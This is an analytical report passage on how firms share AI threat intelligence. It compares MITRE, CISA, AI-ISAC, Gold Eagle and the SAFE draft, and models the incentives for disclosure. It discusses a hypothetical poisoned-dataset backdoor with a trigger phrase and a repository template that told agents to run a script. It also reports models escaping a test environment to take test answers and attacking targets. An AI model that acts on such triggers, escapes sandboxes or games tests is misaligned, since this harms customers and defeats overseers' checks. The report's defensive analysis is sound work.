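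It is harder to tell whether AIS helps its participants. The auditors asked 135 of them for their views, and the ten that replied, all private organisations, said they found it useful. This is weak evidence, because participants who ignore the feed are unlikely to answer a survey about it. As of September 2025, CISA had no immediate plans to close AIS, which costs about $1 million a month to run.

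The federal agencies that receive the indicators gave more detail to their own inspectors general. The joint report of Intelligence Community OIG concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and was generally timely. Some of the individual answers are less flattering:

- The Treasury's security team received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers had become active. (The team took AIS data through an outside aggregator, which may account for some of the delay.)
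- The Commerce Department found that many AIS indicators lacked context, or enough information to tell whether they were still relevant.
- The Energy Department reported "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners, because of the large number of indicators they received.

These are old complaints. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020.

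### Why feeds overlap so little

Threat feeds rarely have many indicators in common, though one would expect good feeds that track the same attackers to do so. In *Reading the Tea leaves*, Li and colleagues (2019) defined measures for comparing feeds and applied them to a broad range of public and commercial sources. They found little overlap and no evidence that larger feeds were more informative. Bouwman and colleagues, summarising this study and a similar one, reported that no two feeds overlapped by more than 10 per cent.

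Li and colleagues looked mainly at free or cheap feeds, so perhaps better feeds would agree with each other more. Bouwman and colleagues could check this because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market-leading vendors. Vendors of this kind charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The two vendors both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. For these groups, only 2.8 per cent of internet addresses, 4.0 per cent of domain names and 2.5 per cent of file hashes appeared in both feeds. The highest overlap for any one group was 21 per cent, for its internet addresses. Four free feeds contained about 188,000 indicators in total, of which three also appeared in one vendor's feed and ten in the other's.

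When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average. That average comes from only 44 indicators, so the exact delay is uncertain, but hardly any of them appeared in the second feed within a week.

If the low overlap means that each vendor sees a small and different part of what attackers do, pooling their indicators would give everyone a much fuller picture. Some of the unique entries may also be mistakes, and there is no complete list of attacks to check them against. Either way, low overlap limits the usefulness of methods that reveal only what two parties both know. Such a method would on average have left out at least 96 per cent of these vendors' indicators for the 22 groups.

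The vendors' customers were not much bothered by gaps in coverage. They preferred small feeds with few false alarms because they wanted to save their analysts' time. All 14 interviewees valued context that helped them explain an alert. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had negative value because its alarms were mostly false and took time to investigate. A network that rewards members for the number of indicators they send would therefore reward the wrong thing. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) suggests judging contributions by whether they are correct, relevant to the other members, useful for recognising attacks, and new.

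### Late hashes and empty fields

Jin and colleagues collected the STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023. Removing duplicates reduced the total from 10.4 million objects to 6.4 million. About 38 per cent of objects repeated something from the same source, and only about 4 per cent repeated something from another source. A recipient can remove such repeats automatically, so they are a smaller problem than they might appear.

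The remaining objects amount to 2,063 a day. Jin and colleagues compare this with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that the testing institute AV-TEST records daily. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of those programs are trivial variants of one another, but the gap is still enormous.

How quickly indicators were shared depended on their type. Jin and colleagues compared the sharing dates with those on VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses with many antivirus engines. About 72 per cent of malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data on the same day as on VirusTotal or earlier. File hashes took much longer to appear. The first known sample of Mirai, a program that hijacks household devices, was on VirusTotal 43 days before one source shared its hash and 55 days before another did. For WannaCry, which encrypts a victim's files and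 demands a ransom, the delays were 96 and 109 days. Some of this time may have passed before anyone understood what the samples were. But Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54 per cent of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, and a hash shared a month later is almost useless against those.

The objects also contained little detail. More than 90 per cent were indicators, mostly plain hashes and web addresses. Only 0.09 per cent of the indicators in the older format included a rule that software could use to detect the attack. About 1.4 per cent of those in the newer format had an expiry date, which is consistent with the Commerce Department's difficulty in telling whether an indicator was still relevant. Of the entries that should have named an attacker, 19 per cent named a technique or a piece of malware instead.

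In a check of accuracy, at least one VirusTotal engine flagged 97 per cent of the web addresses and 78 per cent of the file hashes, but only 51 per cent of the internet addresses and 40 per cent of the domain names. VirusTotal had no record of most of the unflagged hashes. The unflagged internet addresses and domain names could be false alarms or threats that the engines missed, and the data don't show which.

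Jin and colleagues had to leave out 19 services that charged money or admitted only members, so their results describe public feeds. A closed network of firms that know one another might do better. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* and *Proactively Detecting Threats* still use their figures, and no newer measurement on this scale seems to exist.

### Four thousand volunteers

A threat-sharing network can have many members and still add little new information. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, the largest volunteer threat-sharing community known at the time. The coalition had more than 4,000 members and published a free blocklist of malicious domains, but the study found that it mostly collected what industry sources already had.

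One reason was the coalition's quality check, which allowed a domain onto the blocklist only if enough VirusTotal scanners recognised it as malicious. Many of the domains that members submitted failed. The check kept false alarms low, but it also pushed the list towards general abuse such as phishing, against which other defences already existed. According to *Helping hands*, only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the listed domains were related to COVID-19.

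The domains related to COVID-19 were a small part of the list but the most valuable. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected only 25.1 per cent of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4 per cent of all the domains. So the volunteers found domains that others had missed, mainly on the subject that had brought them together. By using existing scanners to confirm its members' reports, the coalition filtered out many of these new finds.

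### Sharing with everyone or with similar firms

Recipients generally prefer information from organisations like their own. CISA officials told DHS OIG that some participants avoid uncategorised data and instead use data sets tailored to their sector, which AIS does not offer. Of the 14 professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, nine valued a source's fit with their sector, and two had ended a contract because the vendor mostly covered a different sector.

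The idea also appears in research on *collaborative blacklisting*, in which firms combine their logs to predict which internet addresses the next attacks will come from. Preuveneers and Joosen describe a framework by Freudiger and colleagues in which two firms first estimate how much they would gain from sharing, without showing each other their data. If the gain looks worthwhile, they then share an agreed part of the data, such as only the attacks that both have seen.

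Reports from a similar firm are more likely to be relevant, but a firm that has seen exactly the same attacks has little to add. The most useful sharing partner is probably one that faces the same attackers but has noticed something different.

When AI firms share threat intelligence, the relevant similarity between them is a common supplier. A hospital and an online shop are in different industries and have few attackers in common, but if their AI assistants are built on the same poisoned dataset, each needs the other's report. Existing sharing centres are organised by industry, so they would put the two in separate networks. Grouping firms by supplier is difficult because they often do not know that they have one in common.

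### Which results apply to AI incidents

Like existing networks, an AI threat-sharing network would probably depend on a few contributors. Finding a backdoor takes skill and access that most product makers lack, and the November 2026 reports on Hugging Face came from two specialists, Malspark and JFrog. If one such contributor left, the network could lose most of its reports.

Missing context would do more harm in AI threat sharing than in ordinary cyber security. A firm can block an internet address at its firewall without further context, but if it receives only a trigger phrase, it doesn't know which datasets to search or which models to test.

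When the coalition checked the quality of reports, antivirus programs missed the Mir2k trojan, and a backdoor created by poisoned data leaves no malicious file for them to find. A network that waited for existing scanners to confirm each report would reject many of the most important reports. Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures don't apply to poisoned data because it has no equivalent of VirusTotal, so an AI network would need another way to recognise false reports.

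Delay matters less for some AI indicators. Firms keep datasets for years and train on them repeatedly, so the hash of a poisoned dataset can still prevent harm a month after someone discovers the poisoning. The base-model developer in the refund case needs the hash only before its next training run. Delay matters more for a template attack like Mir2k's, which is closer to ordinary malware because the attacker changed the files twice in one day.

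The low overlap between feeds is the hardest result to apply to AI. A criminal group can use thousands of addresses, so two observers can easily see different ones. AI firms often build on the same few base models and popular datasets, so several victims of one poisoned dataset could hold identical training examples and discover the same trigger phrase. The models they train would have different hashes. Overlap is therefore probably higher for poisoned examples and triggers than for model files, but nobody has measured either.

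An AI network would also handle far fewer reports. Malspark found five malicious models in more than three million repositories. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, a handful of analysts could read every report and ask the sender about it, which nobody can do with ten million indicators a year. Such a network is more likely to receive too few reports than too many, though this could change if attackers use AI agents to produce variants in bulk.

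## Where can firms report and learn of AI incidents today?

A firm that finds a poisoned dataset can report it to CISA or to MITRE, the research organisation that helped develop STIX. The newer channels are less suited to such a report. Gold Eagle, a US federal group announced in July 2026, exchanges information about flaws in ordinary software. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has the most detailed rules, but it mainly covers AI agents that break into other people's systems, and it was still a draft in September 2026.

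| Channel | Who may report | Who sees the reports | What it removes first | Is it running? | Fit with poisoning and tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Trusted contributors | Identities | Open since October 2024 | Good |
| CISA's AI playbook | AI providers, developers and users | CISA, and partners within the sender's limits | Depends on the sender's label | Published January 2025 | Good |
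| Government AI-ISAC | Probably AI firms and infrastructure operators | Undecided | Undecided | No, and no date as of February 2026 | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and providers of essential services | The participants and the government | Not announced | Announced July 2026 | Poor |
| SAFE | Members | SAFE, with parts going to affected firms and the public | Identities, in shared findings | No, still a draft | Partial |

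### MITRE's exchange for contributors

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 to share reports of attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an incident through a public website. MITRE anonymises the data and passes it to trusted contributors in a format based on STIX.

An organisation that submits an incident becomes a candidate for this community. This rule encourages firms to contribute and makes it harder for people to join just to find attacks they could copy. But it tends to exclude firms that need a warning. In the refund case, product maker C has noticed nothing, so it has nothing to submit. C would receive the fine-tuning firm's report only if it had already joined for some other reason.

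The exchange clearly covers poisoning and tampering. MITRE built it around ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which has entries for poisoned training data and compromised AI supply chains. The fine-tuning firm could describe the backdoor in terms recipients already use.

The report is less certain to reach the right firms. The 16 organisations that worked on the wider project include banks, security vendors, a hospital company and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most buy or protect AI products, and few develop large models. The community that receives the reports may have different members, but a base-model developer about to train on the bad conversations could easily be outside it.

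*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists four goals for MITRE in 2025, including speeding up the confidential exchange of incident reports and combining existing tools for scanning and attacking models on a common platform. The platform would let a firm send others a vulnerability report they can reproduce. This would help with backdoors, because a recipient has little reason to retrain a model based only on an unfamiliar firm's claim. Neither the plan nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports or the time they take to reach members. MITRE has since analysed incidents involving the AI agent OpenClaw, which shows that the ATLAS catalogue is still active but not that firms use the confidential exchange.

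### Reporting to CISA

CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with private firms and other governments. The playbook describes how AI providers, developers and users can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA, what to include, and what CISA may do with the information. It doesn't create a new network. A sender can limit who sees a report by giving it a Traffic Light Protocol label.

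The playbook covers attacks on AI systems themselves, so the fine-tuning firm could send CISA the dataset's hash and the trigger phrase, perhaps labelled AMBER. Unlike the dataset supplier, CISA has no sales to protect, and it can call firms that don't belong to any sharing network. But CISA doesn't know who bought the dataset either, so it would have to get the list of buyers from the supplier.

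It might also take a while for the report to reach someone who understands it. In February 2026, CISA was working to rebuild its depleted workforce, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. An analyst who mostly handles malware may not immediately see why an odd phrase in a customer-service conversation matters.

### The government's AI-ISAC

The White House called for a dedicated sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan gave the job, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and an AI standards centre within the Commerce Department. The centre would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors such as finance and healthcare. (A private body that launched in October 2025 has the same name but is a separate organisation.)

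More than six months after the plan, the centre had still not been set up. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen, who heads CISA's cybersecurity division, describes "a pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options for balancing government and industry leadership, and says he knows of no timeline. The choice matters to a firm reporting its own lapse because it largely determines whether officials or competitors read the report first.

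According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. That would suit the refund case, where the affected firms have only an AI supply chain in common. But the centre may not deal with poisoning. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help warn firms of sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, and only the last involves attacks on AI. The plan also directs the information to critical infrastructure, so a maker of shopping assistants might not qualify to receive it.

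Andersen said the government wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel the need to set up a parallel group. By then the private AI-ISAC had existed for about four months, and the proposal for SAFE followed in August.

### Gold Eagle and software flaws

The government moved faster on software flaws. An executive order in June 2026 told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA and the National Security Agency. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that AI firms and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. In July, the White House announced a coordination group that appears to implement this part of the order.

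Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a US group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that AI systems have found in their software, so that they don't duplicate one another's work. ICT Business' *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group* calls the group Gold Eagle and adds that it aims to give defenders a prioritised list of what to fix.

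This makes sense for ordinary software. If two banks use the same program, only one has to scan it, and both can install the same patch. The arrangement would also work for a flaw in a program that loads AI models. But the refund backdoor is in what the model learned, so no software vendor can patch it. The fine-tuning firm has to remove the 300 conversations and retrain the model.

Smaller AI firms may also struggle to tell whether Gold Eagle concerns them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source models take part but did not name them. The announcement mentions no role for dataset suppliers or fine-tuning firms. Nobody is required to report anything, which is consistent with the rest of the order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* says the administration governs AI mainly through security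 and procurement measures and avoids a regulatory regime.

### What SAFE would make firms report

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations formed on 27 July 2026, proposed SAFE. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August. The foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes a confidential channel for AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would analyse what it receives, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them.

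Firms could choose whether to join, but members would accept a duty to report. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the duty applies if an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt an event from reporting.

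That clause makes sense given that two AI companies had just disclosed attacks by their own models. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

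The three kinds of event fit the refund case badly because the model itself has been compromised. The assistant has permission to approve refunds, so it does not enter any system without authorisation, and it leaks no confidential information. The backdoor would have to count as a near miss. The draft would also have treated the two November attackers on Hugging Face differently. Mir2k's trojan was ordinary malware packed inside a model file and involved no AI system malfunctioning. The template from timdedid told AI agents to download and run a script, so the draft would clearly have covered an agent that obeyed and then leaked passwords.

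The Linux Foundation describes a wider scope, in which SAFE's reviews would also cover models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operations and supply-chain dependencies. SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. A reusable test would be useful against the refund backdoor because C could run it too. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that the Linux Foundation's post never mentions agents, whereas Nvidia's is explicitly about them. The backers have therefore described the scope differently, and the final version could settle it by listing poisoned data and tampered models as reportable events.

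### The evidence members would keep

After an incident, members would preserve the prompts, the agent's traces (records of its steps), its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a critical commentary on the draft, adds human interventions.

In the refund case, these records would show whether anyone had used the trigger phrase and how much money had gone out. A, B and the online shops would hold most of them, since the fine-tuning firm doesn't answer the shops' customers. But the records wouldn't show where the backdoor came from. To trace it, an investigator needs the dataset as delivered, the supplier's records of who contributed what, the training settings, and copies of the model from before and after. A fine-tuning firm could keep everything on the earlier list and still destroy the best evidence by deleting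 the 300 conversations while cleaning up.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the program is modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. In aviation, pilots and others voluntarily report close calls to NASA, while accident investigators separately read the flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two, which asks more of its members than NASA asks of pilots, who write a page or two from memory. A SAFE member would keep detailed logs that may contain its customers' conversations, and would have to decide how much of them outside experts may see.

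### Applying SAFE's deadlines to the refund case

Suppose all six firms belong to SAFE, SAFE accepts the backdoor as a near miss, and the fine-tuning firm's engineer confirms the backdoor on a Monday. The deadlines come from reports by Axios, TinyFish and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | Duty in the draft | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Notify affected organisations | On Monday, the fine-tuning firm warns A and B |
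| 72 hours | Notify exposed customers | By Thursday, A and B warn the online shops |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | By Friday, SAFE has the fine-tuning firm's account |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | The public learns that there was a backdoor |
| 90 days | Report on remediation | The fine-tuning firm says whether A and B have a clean model |

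The immediate warning probably helps most, because A and B can block the phrase on Monday afternoon, long before they get a new model. But the warning doesn't reach C or the base-model developer, because the fine-tuning firm doesn't know that they bought the same conversations.

The dataset supplier does know. If the fine-tuning firm also tells the supplier on Monday, and the supplier treats its other customers as exposed, C and the base-model developer will hear by Thursday. But the supplier could argue that the 72-hour deadline does not apply, because Cybersecurity Dive takes "exposure" in the draft to mean exposure of data, and no data has leaked.

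If the supplier keeps quiet, the other two firms depend on SAFE. From Friday, SAFE knows that the dataset is bad and that C is a member, but it can't tell that C trained on the dataset. It could ask the supplier for a list of customers or send the dataset's hash to every member. Sending the hash is quicker and doesn't need the supplier's help, but it reveals to all members that someone has found a fault in a product that perhaps only a few firms buy.

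Timing matters most to the base-model developer. If it plans to start training ten days after the engineer's discovery, SAFE has six days from Friday to find and warn the developer. The public report would come about three weeks after training began.

The same deadline would have been too slow for the November attack on Hugging Face. Malspark found the five models on Thursday 26 November, and Hugging Face had disabled them by 28 November. A SAFE member that found them on the same day as Malspark would have had until about Wednesday 2 December to send its confidential report. For attacks like this, only the duty to notify affected organisations at once is fast enough to help.

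The public report after 30 days is the most awkward step. If C still hasn't repaired its assistant, publishing the phrase tells fraudsters how to collect refunds from C's customers. The draft allows for this by making the deadline subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. But a public report that leaves out both the phrase and the dataset's name doesn't help C. The report would also appear under the fine-tuning firm's own name, unless SAFE publishes it on the firm's behalf. The firm could leave out its customers and its training recipe, but it could hardly leave out the fact that it shipped a backdoored model, so SAFE is confidential mainly in the first month.

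A fine-tuning firm can easily meet the 90-day deadline because it can retrain on a cleaned dataset fairly quickly. A base-model developer that had already trained on the conversations might be unwilling to repeat a very expensive training run to remove one backdoor. After 90 days, it might have nothing to report except that it blocks the phrase.

### Who backs SAFE

Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. According to SiliconANGLE, the alliance grew in about a week from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120 organisations, including BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa.

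Joining the Open Secure AI Alliance did not commit its 120 members to reporting incidents. The alliance's web page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites new members to contribute tools, models or research, collaborate on standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it does not mention reporting incidents among these activities. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback against the proposal. But Nvidia was one of the firms that drafted it, and no firm had yet had to hand over an embarrassing report. SAFE also offers no legal immunity to firms that hand over such reports.

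Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, and SiliconANGLE reported that Google was not a member either. If SAFE had been running in July, the two developers whose models caused the incidents behind the proposal would have had no duty to report them. Hugging Face, as a victim and a member, could have reported one of them. The gap is just as serious for poisoning, because many product makers build on these three companies' models. A company outside SAFE might still get a warning if SAFE considered it affected, but it would not have agreed to send warnings itself.

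The alliance's site still listed SAFE as an open request for comments in early September 2026, and no adopted version seems to have followed by December. The draft recommends independent governance that no single vendor or industry controls, and would invite government agencies only as observers. TinyFish objects that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data. In aviation, NASA holds the reports and removes identities before anything enters the database, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Until SAFE has a similar custodian, a firm can't tell who would read its unedited report, and some of the drafters might well be its competitors.

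### A new centre or the existing ones

The IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government doesn't need to create an AI-ISAC. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or custom malware. A sharing centre is useful partly because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first. The IT-ISAC says that it already has dedicated forums for AI threats, that centres in different industries exchange information through a national council, and that the government could already send them whatever it knows about AI threats.

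The IT-ISAC would presumably lose influence, and perhaps members, to a new centre. But others without that interest also worry about duplication. Andersen did not want a government centre too similar to what private firms already have. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also favours building on existing information-sharing mechanisms.

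The comparison with phishing holds only when attackers use AI as a tool. In poisoning and tampering, AI is the target, and the IT-ISAC's post does not discuss such attacks. For these, AI is more like banking or electricity, which have their own centres because defending them takes specialised knowledge. A retail centre's analysts can recognise a phishing email aimed at shops, but they would probably struggle to test a language model for a backdoor.

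Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who supports SAFE, told Muncaster that existing disclosure systems don't suit agents because there is often no patch to issue, no vulnerability identifier to publish and no signature to match. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. The refund backdoor is a partial exception because the hash and the phrase can serve as signatures. But it has no patch either, and a system built around vulnerability numbers and software updates would have trouble handling it.

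More reporting channels do not necessarily help. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that even experienced researchers often don't know where to submit flaws in AI systems, such as *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It also reports that the channels collect different information under incompatible rules, and that the person who finds a flaw has to notify several developers themselves. In response, the Initiative built another channel, FLARE-AI. This could help if it passes one report on to many developers, but otherwise it only adds to the channels researchers have to find.

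The two sides are partly talking about different jobs, checking AI reports and getting warnings to the firms that need them. Few people can confirm a backdoor, and if the few reports are scattered among MITRE, CISA, SAFE and two bodies called AI-ISAC, each may receive too few to notice that several firms have the same problem. These are good reasons to check AI reports in one place. The IT-ISAC's argument is stronger for delivering warnings, because a hospital is more likely to act on a message from a centre it has dealt with for years.

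A small specialist team that shares its findings through the existing centres would therefore probably work better than a complete new network or no new body. MITRE's project already has such a link, since FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre, was a collaborator. In the refund case, the team would confirm the backdoor once. The retail centre could then warn the shops, and the IT-ISAC could warn whichever of A, B, C and the base-model developer were members, but a small product maker that belonged to no centre would still not be warned.

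## Why do firms keep incidents to themselves?

A good channel helps only if the fine-tuning firm uses it. Reporting the refund backdoor would take staff time, hurt the firm's reputation and perhaps drive away customers, while most of the benefit would go to others. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 2000s, and they generally predict that firms will share too little, or nothing at all, unless something changes their incentives. The models and most of the survey evidence concern ordinary cyber security. Sharing is also harder in an AI supply chain because the firms that need the warning are often suppliers or customers of the firm that found the problem, or rivals that buy from the same supplier.

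### Relying on another firm's spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount. If the other firm shares what it knows, part of that firm's spending also lowers this firm's risk. Each firm then chooses the spending that minimises its expected cost:

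P(x, θz) × L + x

Here x is the firm's own spending, z is the other firm's spending, θ is the fraction of its security information that the other firm shares, L is the loss from a breach, and P is the chance of one.

In the simplest version, shared information protects a firm as well as its own security spending does. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and each shares half of what it knows. Each then spends about 6.7, because 6.7 plus half of the other firm's 6.7 is again 10. Sharing substitutes for a third of each firm's spending, and both firms are as safe as before.

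In other versions, sharing changes how safe the firms are. With one of Gordon and colleagues' formulas for P, and a loss of 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If both firms share three quarters of what they know, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5 per cent. With another formula, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending so much that its risk rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more in spending than it adds to its expected loss.

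In the model, both firms gain if somebody makes them share, but they share nothing if they are free to choose. When one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and has less to offer in return. This is a form of *free-riding*, which means benefiting from what others spend or report without contributing. The result is stronger than it looks, because Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry and did not include damage to reputation, either of which would give firms a further reason to keep quiet.

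Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for other members' actual losses, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected under full sharing. The charges average zero if everyone shares fully, but a firm that hides an incident pays for the losses this causes other members. However, the sharing centre would have to verify every member's losses, which would be difficult when members hide incidents from it.

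### Sharing between rivals

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. In it, two firms sell competing products. They first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak, which would drive away some of its customers. But customers also have more confidence in a firm if its rival shares information with it.

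This confidence directly benefits the rival, not the firm that shares. The sharing firm gains indirectly, because a rival in greater demand raises its prices, which lets the sharing firm charge more too. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that this gain outweighs the risk of a leak when firms share little, but not when they share everything. Under that assumption, firms share some but never all of their information.

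In this model sharing encourages spending. If one firm shares or spends more, the other responds by doing more of both. Firms also share more if their products are close substitutes, because they then have more to gain from weaker price competition. (Their customers pay for part of this gain through higher prices.)

The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about demand. If sharing does nothing to attract customers, Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share nothing. Free-riding can return, too, if security costs rise with sales. For example, a product maker might run a second AI model over every customer message to look for attacks. If a rival sends it the trigger phrase, the product maker can switch to a cheaper text search and cut its prices, so the rival's own security spending has strengthened a competitor.

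I doubt the demand effect is large for AI products. A shop can see that the maker of its assistant belongs to a sharing network, but not whether anyone in the network reports incidents, so a member could gain customers' confidence without reporting its own.

### A report that costs 3 and is worth 10

This example uses invented figures for the six firms in the refund case. Without a warning, each of the five other firms has a 0.3 chance of losing 10 units. A warning lowers that chance to 0.1, so it is worth (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2 units to each firm and 10 units in all. Reporting costs the finder 3 units and brings it nothing. The six firms together would gain 7 units from the report, but the finder would lose 3, so it stays silent.

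The finder may decide differently if it expects to need warnings later. Suppose there is one incident per period, each firm is equally likely to find it, and the others permanently exclude any firm that they catch keeping quiet. In five periods out of six, a member receives a warning worth 2. In the sixth, it has to send one at a cost of 3. Membership is therefore worth, per period:

(5/6 × 2) − (1/6 × 3) = 7/6, or about 1.17

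Let *d* be what a unit in the next period is worth to the firm now. A firm that is very patient has a *d* close to 1. All future periods of membership together are worth 7/6 × d/(1 − d), and the finder puts them at risk to save 3. Reporting pays if:

7/6 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 3, which means d ≥ 0.72

If the others notice only half of all silences, the finder risks half of that future value. This halves the left side, so *d* must be at least 0.84.

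Privacy can help by making a report less embarrassing. If it halves the finder's loss from reporting to 1.5, the finder gains less by staying silent. Membership is also worth more because future reports will be less embarrassing, and its value becomes (5/6 × 2) − (1/6 × 1.5), or about 1.42 per period. If the others still notice every silence, *d* needs to be only 0.51.

| Cost of reporting | Silences noticed | Lowest *d* at which reporting pays |
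|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 0.72 |
| 3 | Half | 0.84 |
| 3 | One in ten | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | All | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | Half | 0.68 |

Privacy might also make it harder to notice when a member stays silent, since nobody can easily tell who sent the anonymous reports. In this example, halving the cost is still worthwhile if the other members notice more than about 41 per cent of silences.

These values are harder to reach when incidents are rare. A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a *d* of about 0.91 if there is one incident a year, and would report even if half of all silences went unnoticed. If incidents are four years apart, *d* falls to 0.68 and the firm stays silent even if the others notice every silence. The risk that the firm or the network will not last until the next incident lowers *d* further. A start-up that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving until then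 would not report in any of the five cases.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models sharing among firms as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone shared. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms can sustain nearly full sharing if they are patient enough, even when judgements about who is sharing are sometimes wrong. These judgements can come from an outside monitor that publishes ratings, or from the firms themselves, which tell one another whom they suspect of holding back. In the second arrangement, a firm's payoff doesn't depend on what it says about others, so it has no reason to lie.

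Naghizadeh and Liu leave it to future work to determine how patient the firms must be for a given accuracy of monitoring. They also assume that monitoring is free and detects concealment more than half of the time. That seems optimistic for a near miss. Firms in their model look for outward signs, such as evidence of an undisclosed breach, and a backdoor that nobody has used produces none. If the fine-tuning firm deletes the 300 conversations and retrains the model, the other firms may never find out, so the row where one silence in ten is noticed is perhaps more realistic.

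### What the example leaves out

The assumption that every firm is equally likely to find the next incident is important, because a firm that expects to find more than 40 per cent of incidents loses more from membership than it gains, and the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to share. Finding backdoors takes unusual skill, so the firms that are best at it may have the least reason to stay. A network would probably have to pay them, or rely on security companies that want the publicity.

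Exclusion also hurts the firms that impose it, because they lose the excluded firm's reports. After one exclusion, membership is worth only 5/6 per period to each of the remaining five, and the lowest *d* at which they will report rises from 0.72 to 0.78. A second exclusion raises it to 0.86. Members who foresee this may prefer to forgive a silent firm, in which case the threat of exclusion won't deter firms from staying silent.

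The example treats a report as all or nothing, but the fine-tuning firm could send A and B an "improved" model without saying what was wrong with the old one. This would protect its customers, and therefore much of its income, with almost no harm to its reputation. C and the base-model developer would still not learn about the problem. I think this kind of quiet repair, which the example leaves out, is the most likely outcome.

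The example also leaves out competition. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a firm may want to conceal how to prevent an attack if it expects a victim's customers to switch to its product. If A found the backdoor, it might benefit from C's losses. The example also holds security spending fixed, so the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe can't occur. Finally, it ignores false reports and legal exposure, which could raise the cost of a report well above 3.

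### What surveys say about reluctance

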